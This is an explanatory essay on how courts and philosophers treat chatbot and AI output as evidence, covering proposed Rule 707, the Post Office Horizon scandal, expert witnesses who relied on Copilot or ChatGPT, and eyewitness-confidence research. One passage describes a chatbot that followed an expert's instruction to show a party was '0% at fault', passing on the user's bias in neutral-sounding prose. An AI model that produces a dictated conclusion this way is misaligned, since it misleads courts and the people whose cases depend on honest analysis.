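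In its best reply to Roth, the Justice Department told the committee that a general outside test of forensic software is "meaningless", because each laboratory must validate the software for its own instruments, staff and uses. Laboratories do need to check their own set-ups. But an outside test can find a fault shared by every laboratory's copy, and a laboratory with no reason to suspect the software may not look for one.

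Some of Roth's safeguards would work less well for language models. An expert with access to an ordinary program's source code may be able to find the line that causes an error, but nobody can do that with a language model. Permission to run many tests on the version that gave the answer is more useful, but the company may have retired that version before the trial starts.

### Presuming that computers work

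Before a document reaches the jury, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. Authentication usually does little to show that the contents are accurate. For example, a genuine printout from Copilot can describe a match that never happened.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does, which is a lower standard than Rule 702 sets. A lawyer might therefore try to bring in AI output by having an operator testify that the program usually works.

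Edward Imwinkelried, a leading evidence scholar, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because he thinks questions about a system's accuracy belong with the rules on reliability. Capra, the committee's reporter, agreed that the provision was in the wrong place but worried that repeal could cause trouble for simple devices such as scales and blood-pressure machines.

An essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, looked for federal court opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with the provision. It found 19, nearly all about data from devices such as phones, computers and GPS trackers, and none about scales or blood-pressure machines. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in only two of the cases.

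Repeal would therefore probably disrupt little. Written opinions also show little sign that lawyers are using the provision to get AI evidence admitted. The committee's draft note to Rule 707 would prevent this anyway, because it states that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) isn't enough.

English courts have been more trusting of computers. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement on the Law Commission's advice. The courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

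The Post Office scandal showed the harm this presumption could do. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that sometimes reported shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, used Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. The presumption left defendants to produce evidence of a fault, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have revealed one.

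The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The presumption contributed to these convictions, but so did the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. A defendant might have used that information to rebut the presumption.

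In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed that April. In response, Shilun Zhou, a doctoral student whose article HKU Law discusses in *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026), applied England's criminal hearsay statute to chatbot opinions. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the statute already requires the party using the statement to prove that the information was accurate. This requirement would help if an officer had typed false details into a chatbot, but not if the chatbot had given a false answer to an accurate question.

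A presumption that the computer was working properly doesn't address the main risk of a language model, which is that it can produce false statements without malfunctioning. Horizon's false shortfalls came from malfunctions, but Copilot may have been working properly when it produced the West Ham match, because the same process of predicting text produces both true and false sentences. A court could correctly presume that Copilot was working and still have no reason to believe its answer.

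### The case for leaving the rules alone

In a letter to the committee in February 2026, the Justice Department called draft Rule 707 largely "a technology-centered solution in search of a problem". It argued that the rule would add almost nothing, because Rule 702 already applies to conclusions that require expertise and Rule 707 wouldn't apply to any others. Judges can also exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead than to help, and refuse to let ordinary witnesses give opinions on technical matters.

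The department is the country's largest litigator, and it uses a great deal of machine output that courts now readily accept, such as toll records, security footage and door-entry logs. It fears that a new rule would let opponents contest all of this. In medical negligence cases, for example, doctors interpret traces of a baby's heartbeat but cannot explain the monitor's electronics. Finding a second expert to explain them would add to the cost of every case.

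The department also complained that if it lost a challenge to one of its tools, defendants everywhere would cite the ruling, while a win wouldn't prevent the next challenge. This does put the department at a disadvantage, but if a court has found a tool unreliable, defendants elsewhere have good reason to bring that up.

Owens, the Idaho federal defender, replied that the problem is already occurring in criminal trials. Police officers and record-keepers present the output of tools that match patterns or enhance recordings, although they never tested these tools and can't explain how they work. Judges often rule on such evidence without a written opinion, so the lack of reported cases doesn't show that the problem is rare. Owens named no cases, so it is hard to tell how common it is. Law360 reports that other civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges are accepting AI evidence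 at face value.

Owens has the better argument about the rules themselves. Rule 702 governs expert opinions, and an officer who repeats ChatGPT's conclusion is only reporting what was on a screen. Most judges would probably exclude this testimony as misleading, but it isn't clear that they could require an expert. Shapiro asked whether judges' general power over how parties present evidence allowed them to. Capra doubted that it did, and replied that courts had admitted machine output without an expert.

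Bloomberg Law suggested in May that the long wait for Rule 707 may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule, but that would require someone to count the cases that never produce a written opinion. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, has already surveyed federal judges about deepfakes and could ask them similar questions about AI output offered without an expert.

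### How existing rules have caught AI errors

In the best-known cases so far, AI output reached the court through a human expert. Existing rules should work best in such cases, and on the whole they have worked.

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York. A son claimed that his aunt had cost him money by keeping a property until 2022, and his damages expert, Charles Ranson, compared the 2022 sale with one in 2008. Expert Witness Profiler's *Trust and Estate Expert Witness’ Copilot-Generated Damage Estimate Rejected* notes that Ranson lacked relevant real estate experience. He had used Copilot to check his calculations, but on the stand he couldn't remember his prompt or say what sources Copilot used or how it worked.

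The judge then tried Copilot on three court computers, asking what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. When the judge asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot replied that experts should always verify them first.

The three amounts differ by only about 0.3%, which matters less than Ranson's failure to account for fund fees and taxes, but they show that Copilot's calculation wasn't repeatable. Copilot's answer about its own reliability is much weaker evidence. If Copilot had replied that its calculations were fit for court, the judge would have been right to ignore that reply, and the same process produced its actual, more cautious one.

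The court had a better reason for rejecting the calculations, which was that nobody had offered any evidence that Copilot was reliable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), it also held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI in expert evidence, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing before a court admits it. (New York still uses the general-acceptance test that federal courts abandoned in 1993.)

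Courts don't always exclude the opinion of an expert who has consulted a chatbot. A federal court in New York admitted the opinion of an expert on axe design who had asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to a handle. He asked after finishing his report, and the answer matched his opinion. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that the judge saw "little risk" that using ChatGPT had impaired the expert's judgment. The judge could assess the expert's opinion without deciding whether ChatGPT was reliable.

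Understanding a tool isn't always enough, either. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case, the judge excluded the testimony of a damages expert who relied on scores from two patent-analysis tools. The expert couldn't explain how the first calculated its scores. He understood the second, which its makers bill as AI-powered, but he gave equal weight to all its inputs without saying why. One input was the number of inventors listed on a patent, which the judge called a "dubious" guide to the patent's value.

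Invented citations are easier to catch because anyone can look them up. *Kohls v. Ellison* was a challenge to a Minnesota law against political deepfakes. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, submitted a sworn declaration supporting the state. The other side's lawyers noticed that it cited two articles that didn't exist. Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft the declaration, and the model had supplied the citations.

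In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration, writing that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility". She didn't fault him for using AI in his research. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *AI Expert’s Report Deemed Unreliable Due to “Hallucinations” Within* notes her suggestion that lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

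A toxicologist in a case about contaminated blood-pressure drugs fared better, although his report had ten bad citations after he used an AI tool to search for studies. The defendants said he had repeatedly testified that the nonexistent articles were real, while the plaintiffs said the errors mostly affected background material. A retired judge appointed by the court to decide such disputes found the toxicologist's method otherwise sound and left the errors to cross-examination, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025). The defendants appealed, but they won the case on summary judgment, so the district judge never had to settle the point.

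Similar errors can therefore lead to exclusion in one federal court and to awkward questions in another. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes the same range, from a mild admonishment to the loss of the expert's whole opinion.

An expert witness's use of ChatGPT came to light in a Texas case over a 2020 factory explosion that killed three people in Houston. The plaintiffs blamed 3M, which had serviced the plant's gas detectors. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), 3M paid an engineer named Autenrieth $90,000 for a 30-page report on the accident. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that a five-page document among Autenrieth's papers looked like AI writing. The lawyers paused his deposition (sworn questioning before trial) for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT logs, which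 ran to 350 pages.

*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) takes its title from an instruction that Autenrieth, 3M's expert witness, gave ChatGPT. He also uploaded pictures of gas-detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" The plaintiffs claimed that he had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, so the plaintiffs called him to testify instead. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his credentials, according to Irish Legal News.

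The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal. It is hard to know how much the ChatGPT logs affected the result, because 3M was also found partly responsible in two similar cases.

Someone who wants a human expert to reach a convenient conclusion can hint at it in conversation, without leaving a written record. The Point (2026) observes that a chatbot can't pick up on such hints, so its user has to put the request in writing. At least one American court has since held that the other side can demand an expert's prompts as part of the expert's method. Records of prompts could make some kinds of bias easier to prove than before AI.

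But these were all civil cases, where each side has broad rights to demand documents and question the other's experts before trial. Defendants in federal criminal cases have narrower rights to documents and can rarely take depositions. If a police officer reads a chatbot's conclusion to the jury, the defence may have no log to examine and no expert to question.

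## The case that a model does not testify

Bellin and Roth both look for ways to make up for the fact that nobody can cross-examine a chatbot. Some philosophers would go further and reject the comparison with witnesses, because a person who tells you something takes responsibility for it and a chatbot can't. If they are right, a chatbot's answer isn't testimony, however confident it sounds, and we shouldn't trust it in the way we trust people. (Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in court or out of it.)

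### What makes someone's word a reason

A friend tells you that your team won last night, and you believe it. Philosophers disagree about what entitles you to.

Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, think you need evidence that a speaker is reliable before you're entitled to believe them, and that this evidence can't itself rest on what people have told you. You may well have such evidence about a friend, for example if he has told you about several new puppies over the years and you saw each one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes people who lack it. A three-year-old hasn't checked whether her parents are usually right, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel doesn't know whether the stranger is reliable. Both still seem entitled to believe what they're told.

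Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Reid argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth and believe each other, and that they have some sense of when a speaker is untrustworthy. This view allows the child and the traveller to believe what they are told, but critics think it excuses gullibility. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be rash because you know nothing about how or why aliens write.

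Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that in telling you something, a speaker explicitly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. A review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. Seeing someone head for the fridge is evidence that there is beer in it, but if they tell you there is, you also have a right to complain if there isn't.

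Supporters of this view, called the assurance view, point out that people who believe something on another's word can leave the speaker to defend it. In an example from Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony*, Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries aren't in the library. If someone challenges you, you don't have to search the shelves. You can say that Frost told you, and Frost then has to justify the claim. Speakers know this can happen, so they have a reason to be careful about what they say.

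Lackey's main objection is that someone who overhears your friend tell you the ice cream shop is open gets no assurance, but seems to have as good a reason as you do to go and buy an ice cream. Moran can accept this, since he thinks the speaker's exposure to complaint is a reason for anyone who knows about it. *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* sets out a harder problem. If an unreliable speaker's assurance counts as a reason, trust creates reasons out of nothing. But if only a reliable speaker's assurance counts, the reason seems to come entirely from the speaker's reliability.

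The most convincing reason that assurance matters is that it tends to make speakers more careful, and so more reliable. But a source that gives no assurance might still be reliable for other reasons.

### Why a model can't give its word

A chatbot can produce the words "I guarantee it", but nobody can hold it to that guarantee. If its answer is false, a user who complains will probably get a fluent apology, but the chatbot faces no consequences and may give the next user the same false answer. On the assurance view, chatbots therefore can't testify, even if they are usually right, because they can't accept responsibility for what they say.

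Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that programs like ChatGPT produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true, from liars, who have to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. The paper distinguishes "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth. It argues that these programs produce at least the soft kind, because their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact and the programs can't be concerned with whether it is true.

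They also reject the word "hallucination", which the chief inspector used for Copilot's error about the West Ham match, because it suggests that Copilot misperceived something when it doesn't perceive at all. But the argument about truth doesn't establish how often a model is right. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people sensibly rely on it because its maker designed it to track the temperature and somebody checked that it does.

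Developers can also train a model to give accurate answers and to indicate when it has none. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that suitable guardrails can keep models from bullshitting, and that the tendency depends on how a particular model is made. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's idea of bullshit doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. That may be right, but it gives little reason to treat a chatbot's statements as testimony.

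The argument from responsibility is therefore the stronger of the two. Better training could make a model behave as if it cared about the truth, but it wouldn't give anyone a right of complaint against the model. The argument's weak point is its assumption that all testimony involves assurance. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes, small children tell us where their toys are, but rarely if ever take responsibility for what they say in Moran's sense. If a toddler can testify without giving an assurance, a chatbot's inability to give one isn't enough to disqualify it.

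### Widening testimony, or finding another speaker

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks philosophers' concept of testimony assumes a human speaker. They assume that a testifier must have intentions, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and be something one can trust rather than merely rely on. He accepts that chatbots meet none of these conditions. But people do form beliefs from what chatbots tell them, and in an earlier paper, *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), he argued that reading an instrument is a poor model for this, because we read instruments for signs, while a chatbot gives us sentences.

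So Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

- the output states a proposition, or lets the user infer one
- an AI generated it and software delivered it, with no other human directly involved
- receiving it feels much like receiving the same thing from a person

A defibrillator that tells you to attach the pads doesn't qualify, because a person composed the message in advance. Nor does a phone reading out a text from your brother. Copilot's sentence about West Ham qualifies easily. (Freiman adds that the proposition must be true before anyone can gain knowledge from it.)

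This label is useful, but it doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe. The third condition concerns how the output comes across, and a chatbot with a warm voice and a realistic face would meet it more fully without being right any more often. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* considers the more cautious option of treating AI systems as testifiers only as a model or analogy. This lets us use what philosophers have learned about choosing between experts without giving AI systems the trust we extend to people.

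Perhaps the real speaker is whoever made the machine. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg wrote that if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, but not the computer. Similarly, someone who trusts a bridge is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Freiman agrees that responsibility has to lie with people and institutions, but leaves open how to divide it among the many who contributed to the output.

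The idea works well for the defibrillator, because somebody at the manufacturer chose those words and can defend them. It works badly for the West Ham match. Nobody at Microsoft considered whether Maccabi had played West Ham that November, so nobody there vouched for it. A company could vouch for its product's general accuracy, but chatbot makers usually warn users that answers may be wrong, which is closer to the opposite. (A court may still hold the company liable, but that is a legal matter and doesn't make the company the author of the sentence.)

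In the Birmingham case, however, the police were the speaker, because they took responsibility for the claim about the match when they put it in their own report. The advisory group was entitled to ask them how they knew. In an ordinary chain of testimony, the police could have passed the question back to whoever told them, and so on back to someone who had seen the match or looked it up. Here the question stopped at the person who had typed the query into Copilot. Anyone who repeats a chatbot's answer without saying where it came from turns it into testimony and gives it credibility it didn't have before.

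### Authority without testimony

Some philosophers think a model could deserve deference without being a speaker. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defines an authority as something that is reliable and better placed to know, so an authority needs neither beliefs nor the intention to communicate. On this definition, a system that reads X-rays better than doctors do could be an authority for them.

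A simple argument supports deferring to such a system completely. Suppose a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, the system is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 30% of scans, and the system will be right in three quarters of those disagreements. A doctor who overrules it whenever she feels sure will probably do worse than one who never does.

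Lange rejects complete deference, mainly because the doctor may have information the system lacks. If the patient has just mentioned an old injury that would leave a similar shadow, the doctor can overrule the system in that case and may do better than 90% overall. Lange thinks users should treat the output as one reason among others, and should not defer to it when the question falls outside the system's validated area, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't use.

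These rules are sensible for a tool that does one job, but the first alone would stop users from deferring to a general chatbot on most questions.

Other philosophers refuse to call AI systems authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that only something that can be accountable can be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise. Much of this dispute is about words. A person deciding whether to act on an AI system's X-ray reading needs to know how often such readings are correct, and that doesn't depend on whether the system is called an authority.

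Whether models testify matters most when that number is unknown. It makes no difference to a reductionist, who would want evidence that the source is reliable whether it is a person or a machine. On the assurance view, a chatbot's output is at best ordinary evidence, like a footprint, and has to be interpreted. Non-reductionists have the most to decide, because they hold that testimony deserves trust by default. But Reid based that trust on human dispositions, and a chatbot has a different history. It is a little like the aliens' notebook, except that it learned from human writing and so has picked up a good deal of what people know. Even if the default did extend to chatbots, anyone who knows that they make things up has a reason to suspend it.

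### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Without default trust, a user has to look for reasons to rely on a model. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a very similar situation, in which a layperson hears two experts disagree and knows too little to judge the subject directly. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

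A layperson can sometimes judge whether an expert's argument is sound. More often the premises are too technical, and the layperson can only judge the experts by how they debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman thought quick, smooth replies were weaker evidence, because debaters and well-coached witnesses can learn to give them. He cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

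Smooth answers are evidence that a human expert knows the subject, because they are hard to fake. Suppose 80% of witnesses who know their subject answer smoothly under questioning, and 40% of those who don't. A smooth answer then has a likelihood ratio of 2. A language model writes good prose whether or not it has the facts, so its figures might be 98% and 98%. That gives a ratio of 1, which means a smooth answer is no evidence that the model is right. The model can also argue the other side just as smoothly. Its argument can still be valuable when the user is able to check it. Once a user has worked through a calculation, for example, it doesn't matter that a chatbot produced it.

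Agreement from other experts seems more promising, but Goldman showed that it can be worth nothing. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right 80% of the time, so are they, but hearing from a thousand of them adds nothing to hearing from him. Write $X$ for the first expert's believing a claim $H$, and $Y$ for the second's believing it. The likelihood ratio for the two together is:

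$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction measures how strongly the first expert's opinion supports the claim on its own, and the second measures how much the other expert's agreement adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true if the second expert follows the first only 80% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Agreement adds support only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

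Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common in that text can turn up in all of them. Say two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and you start with no idea of the answer. If one model says "yes", the probability that the answer is yes rises from 50% to 80%. If the models' errors are independent, a second "yes" raises it to 94%. But suppose the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. The second "yes" then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. That raises them from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

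Testers have to measure how much real models' errors overlap, and the overlap will vary with the subject. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume that experts' opinions are independent. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. The assumption is even harder to defend for language models, because their common influence is known from the start. A second model adds more evidence if it reaches its answer in a different way, for example by looking up West Ham's fixture list when the first model answered from its training alone.

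Credentials are a kind of agreement too, since a university gives degrees to people who have mastered what its own experts consider fundamental. A model's exam and benchmark scores are the nearest equivalent, but they reveal less about untested abilities. We know from long experience that a person who can pass a medical exam can usually do many simpler things that the exam leaves out, such as noticing that two patients' notes have been mixed up, but we can't assume the same of a model without testing it.

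Interests look like the model's best category, because it earns no fee and has no career to protect. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange seems too generous in suggesting that AI systems may avoid such conflicts because they work without social or economic pressure. The company that trains a model wants customers to come back, and the user may want a particular answer. 3M's expert witness told ChatGPT what conclusion to reach, and a chatbot that goes along with such a request passes on its user's bias in neutral-sounding prose.

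That leaves the track record, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence. He argued that a layperson could sometimes assess one without knowing the right answers in advance, because questions that only experts can answer today may be easy later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day can look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't fix an engine can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. If someone keeps getting such things right when there were many possible wrong answers, luck is a poor explanation.

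Goldman admitted that checking a human expert's track record is often impractical, since a juror can't research an expert witness's past successes. It should be easier with a model, because a tester can ask it a thousand questions with known answers in an afternoon, more than any human expert would agree to answer.

A traveller can reasonably follow a stranger's directions to a hotel without knowing the stranger's track record, because local people usually know the way and seldom have a reason to mislead. That reasoning doesn't apply to an untested chatbot. But if somebody has checked the chatbot's directions in that city and found 98 out of 100 correct, the traveller may well be better off following the chatbot than the stranger, even though the chatbot has given no assurance and nobody has vouched for that particular route.

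## The case for the eyewitness approach

A track record shows how often a source is right overall, but not whether its confident answers are more reliable than its hesitant ones. Psychologists have studied that question in eyewitnesses since the 1970s. Two leading researchers concluded in 2017 that a witness's confidence is very informative if the police collect it properly, and can be badly misleading if they don't. The same approach would give weight to a language model's "certainly" only if the model said it under conditions in which its confidence had been tested.

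### From trusting certainty to distrusting it

In January 1965 a man with a knife attacked a woman at her home in Tennessee. Over the next seven months she looked at several suspects and at least 30 photographs without identifying anyone. Then two detectives walked a man named Biggers past her at the police station, and she said she had "no doubt" he was the attacker. Two lower federal courts held that showing her a single man was so suggestive that it violated his right to a fair process. In *Neil v. Biggers*, Justice Powell (1972) wrote for the Supreme Court that her identification was reliable enough for the jury to hear. He told judges to consider how good a view the witness had, how closely she paid attention, how accurate her earlier description was, how much time had passed, and how certain she was when she identified the suspect. The Court kept these factors five years later in *Manson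 v. Brathwaite*.

Those factors concern admissibility, but jurors deciding how much weight to give an identification got similar advice. For about thirty years, California's highest court approved instructions that told jurors to consider a witness's certainty. A later version listed 15 questions, including "How certain was the witness when he or she made an identification?"

Meanwhile, the research seemed to show that a witness's certainty was almost useless as a sign of accuracy. Early studies mostly found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By 2016, DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined many of these cases and found that the mistaken witnesses had all been highly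 confident at trial.

Courts have changed what they tell jurors about an eyewitness's certainty. In 2005 Georgia's supreme court told judges to stop inviting jurors to consider it. After *State v. Henderson* (2011), New Jersey's judges began telling jurors that "eyewitness confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". California followed a decade later in *People v. Lemcke*, a case that shows how a witness's certainty can grow. Justice Groban (2021) describes how a man beat and robbed a woman at a motel. While she was under anaesthesia in hospital, a police officer showed her six photographs. She picked out Charles Rudd, saying she recognised his nose, mouth and jaw area. About three months later a detective showed her the same picture of Rudd and asked whether it was the one she had chosen. He then showed her six photographs of other men, and she pointed back to Rudd's and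 said "for sure" it was him. At trial she identified Rudd before she could see where he was sitting, and explained that it was logical he would be there. The prosecutor told the jury she had been "certain the entire time".

None of this shows she was wrong about Rudd, and the court upheld his conviction. But Groban found "near unanimity" among researchers that confidence is generally a poor guide to accuracy, and told trial judges to leave out the certainty question unless the defendant wanted it. California revised its instruction in March 2022. Justia's *CALCRIM No. 315. Eyewitness Identification* (2006) reproduces the new text, which includes questions about whether outside information or police procedures increased the witness's confidence.

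Those questions are better than the old one. They assume that certainty can be informative until somebody interferes with it. Wixted and Wells (2017) argued roughly the same in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, and thought the courts had drawn too broad a lesson from the research.

### How a low correlation can hide a good signal

In 1995 Sporer and colleagues reviewed 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 between confidence and accuracy among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup. Courts and many psychologists took this to mean that confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. But Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed a year later that the statistic was part of the problem, because even perfectly calibrated witnesses can produce a low correlation.

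Score each witness 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the witnesses are perfectly calibrated, the correlation between those scores and their stated confidence is:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation (the spread) of the witnesses' stated confidence, and $p$ is the share of them who are right.

Suppose half of a group say they are 70% sure, the other half say 90%, and they are all perfectly calibrated. The standard deviation of their confidence is 0.1. Since 80% of them are right, the standard deviation of their accuracy is 0.4, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. In a second group, also perfectly calibrated, half say 10% and half say 90%, so the correlation is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. People who say 90% are right nine times out of ten in both groups. The first group has a lower correlation only because its members don't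 differ much in how sure they are.

The correlation is a reasonable summary of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across a whole group. But a juror usually has one witness and wants to know how often people who are that sure are right. Wixted and Wells obtained the original data from three of the experiments in the 1995 review and calculated this directly. The average correlation was only 0.37, yet accuracy rose from 61.4% at the lowest confidence level to 97.0% at the highest.

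### How often confident witnesses are right

Most of the evidence comes from staged crimes. Volunteers watch a video of someone snatching a purse, for example, and then try to find the thief in a lineup, usually of photographs. Half of the lineups include the thief among similar-looking innocent people, known as fillers, and in the other half another innocent person takes his place.

A witness who picks a filler has made a mistake, but a harmless one, because the police already know that fillers are innocent. Wixted and Wells therefore counted only the witnesses who picked the suspect. At each level of confidence they calculated:

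$$\text{suspect accuracy} = \frac{\text{guilty suspects picked}}{\text{guilty suspects picked} + \text{innocent suspects picked}}$$

Few of the experiments had designated an innocent suspect in the lineups without the thief. For the rest, Wixted and Wells estimated how often witnesses picked an innocent suspect by dividing the total number of mistaken picks from those lineups by the number of people in each lineup. If highly confident witnesses correctly pick the thief 80 times, and pick an innocent person 80 times from eight-person lineups without the thief, about 10 of those 80 mistaken picks would have been of the suspect. Suspect accuracy is then 80 / (80 + 10), or 89%.

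Their main figures come from 15 experiments that recorded confidence from 0 to 100. They also used lineups from real robbery investigations in Houston, where they had to estimate accuracy because nobody knew for certain who was guilty.

| Evidence | Accuracy at lowest confidence | Accuracy at highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three experiments from the 1995 review | 61.4% | 97.0% |
| 15 experiments with a 0–100 scale | 63.7% | 97.1% |
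| Houston police lineups (estimated) | about 50% | about 97% |

In the 15 experiments, "lowest" confidence means a rating of 0 to 20, and "highest" means 90 to 100. Random picking would generally be right about 50% of the time, so hesitant identifications were only a little better than chance. Accuracy for highly confident witnesses ranged only from 94.2% to 99.7%.

The Houston estimate also depends on how often witnesses picked fillers. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so if the lineups were fair, mistaken witnesses should have picked an innocent suspect about a fifth as often as they picked a filler. That implies about 3 of the 72 suspect identifications were wrong and 96% were correct. A more formal model gave about 97%.

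These percentages make witnesses look like better judges of their own memories than they are. In a large experiment by Brewer and Wells, people who were 90% to 100% confident were right 84.9% of the time when picks of fillers counted as errors. With six-person lineups, the same performance would give a suspect accuracy of about 97%. The second figure is higher because most mistaken picks would be of fillers, who are known to be innocent, and suspect accuracy leaves those picks out.

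A plausible reason for confidence to track accuracy is that a face that closely matches a witness's memory usually belongs to the person the witness saw, and people learn from everyday life that a strong sense of recognition is usually right. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with a standard model of memory. In their example, witnesses make a highly confident correct identification in 37% of lineups that contain the culprit, and a highly confident false one in only 2% of those that don't. For low confidence, the figures are 13% and 9%. The likelihood ratio is 18.5 for high-confidence identifications and about 1.4 for low-confidence ones.

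This also helps to explain why highly confident witnesses were about as accurate as those in easier conditions even when experimenters made them wait a week, distracted them or put a weapon in the scene. Witnesses generally remembered faces less well in these harder conditions, but they adjusted their confidence to match. Such adjustment has limits, at least outside lineups. In a different kind of recognition test, the accuracy of highly confident answers fell to about 70% when people had seen the faces from the greatest distances.

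### Five conditions and what they prevent

The high figures apply to what Wixted and Wells call pristine conditions, meaning a first identification test that meets five requirements.

A lineup should have only one suspect and at least five fillers, who are people known to be innocent. If everyone in the lineup is a suspect, a witness who guesses will always incriminate somebody, so picking a suspect is not evidence that the witness recognized the culprit.

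The suspect also shouldn't stand out in the lineup. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only one man in the lineup has one, she can choose him without remembering his face. Police can check for this by giving the description to people who never saw the crime and asking them to pick out the suspect. In a fair six-person lineup, they should succeed about one time in six.

This condition has the best-documented effect on confident identifications. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a video of a culprit with a distinctive feature such as a black eye. Highly confident identifications were right about 66% of the time when only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, and about 86% of the time when everyone had it or the researchers covered it up. Another experiment used a slightly altered photograph of the culprit as the innocent suspect, and the accuracy of confident identifications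 fell to nearly 70%.

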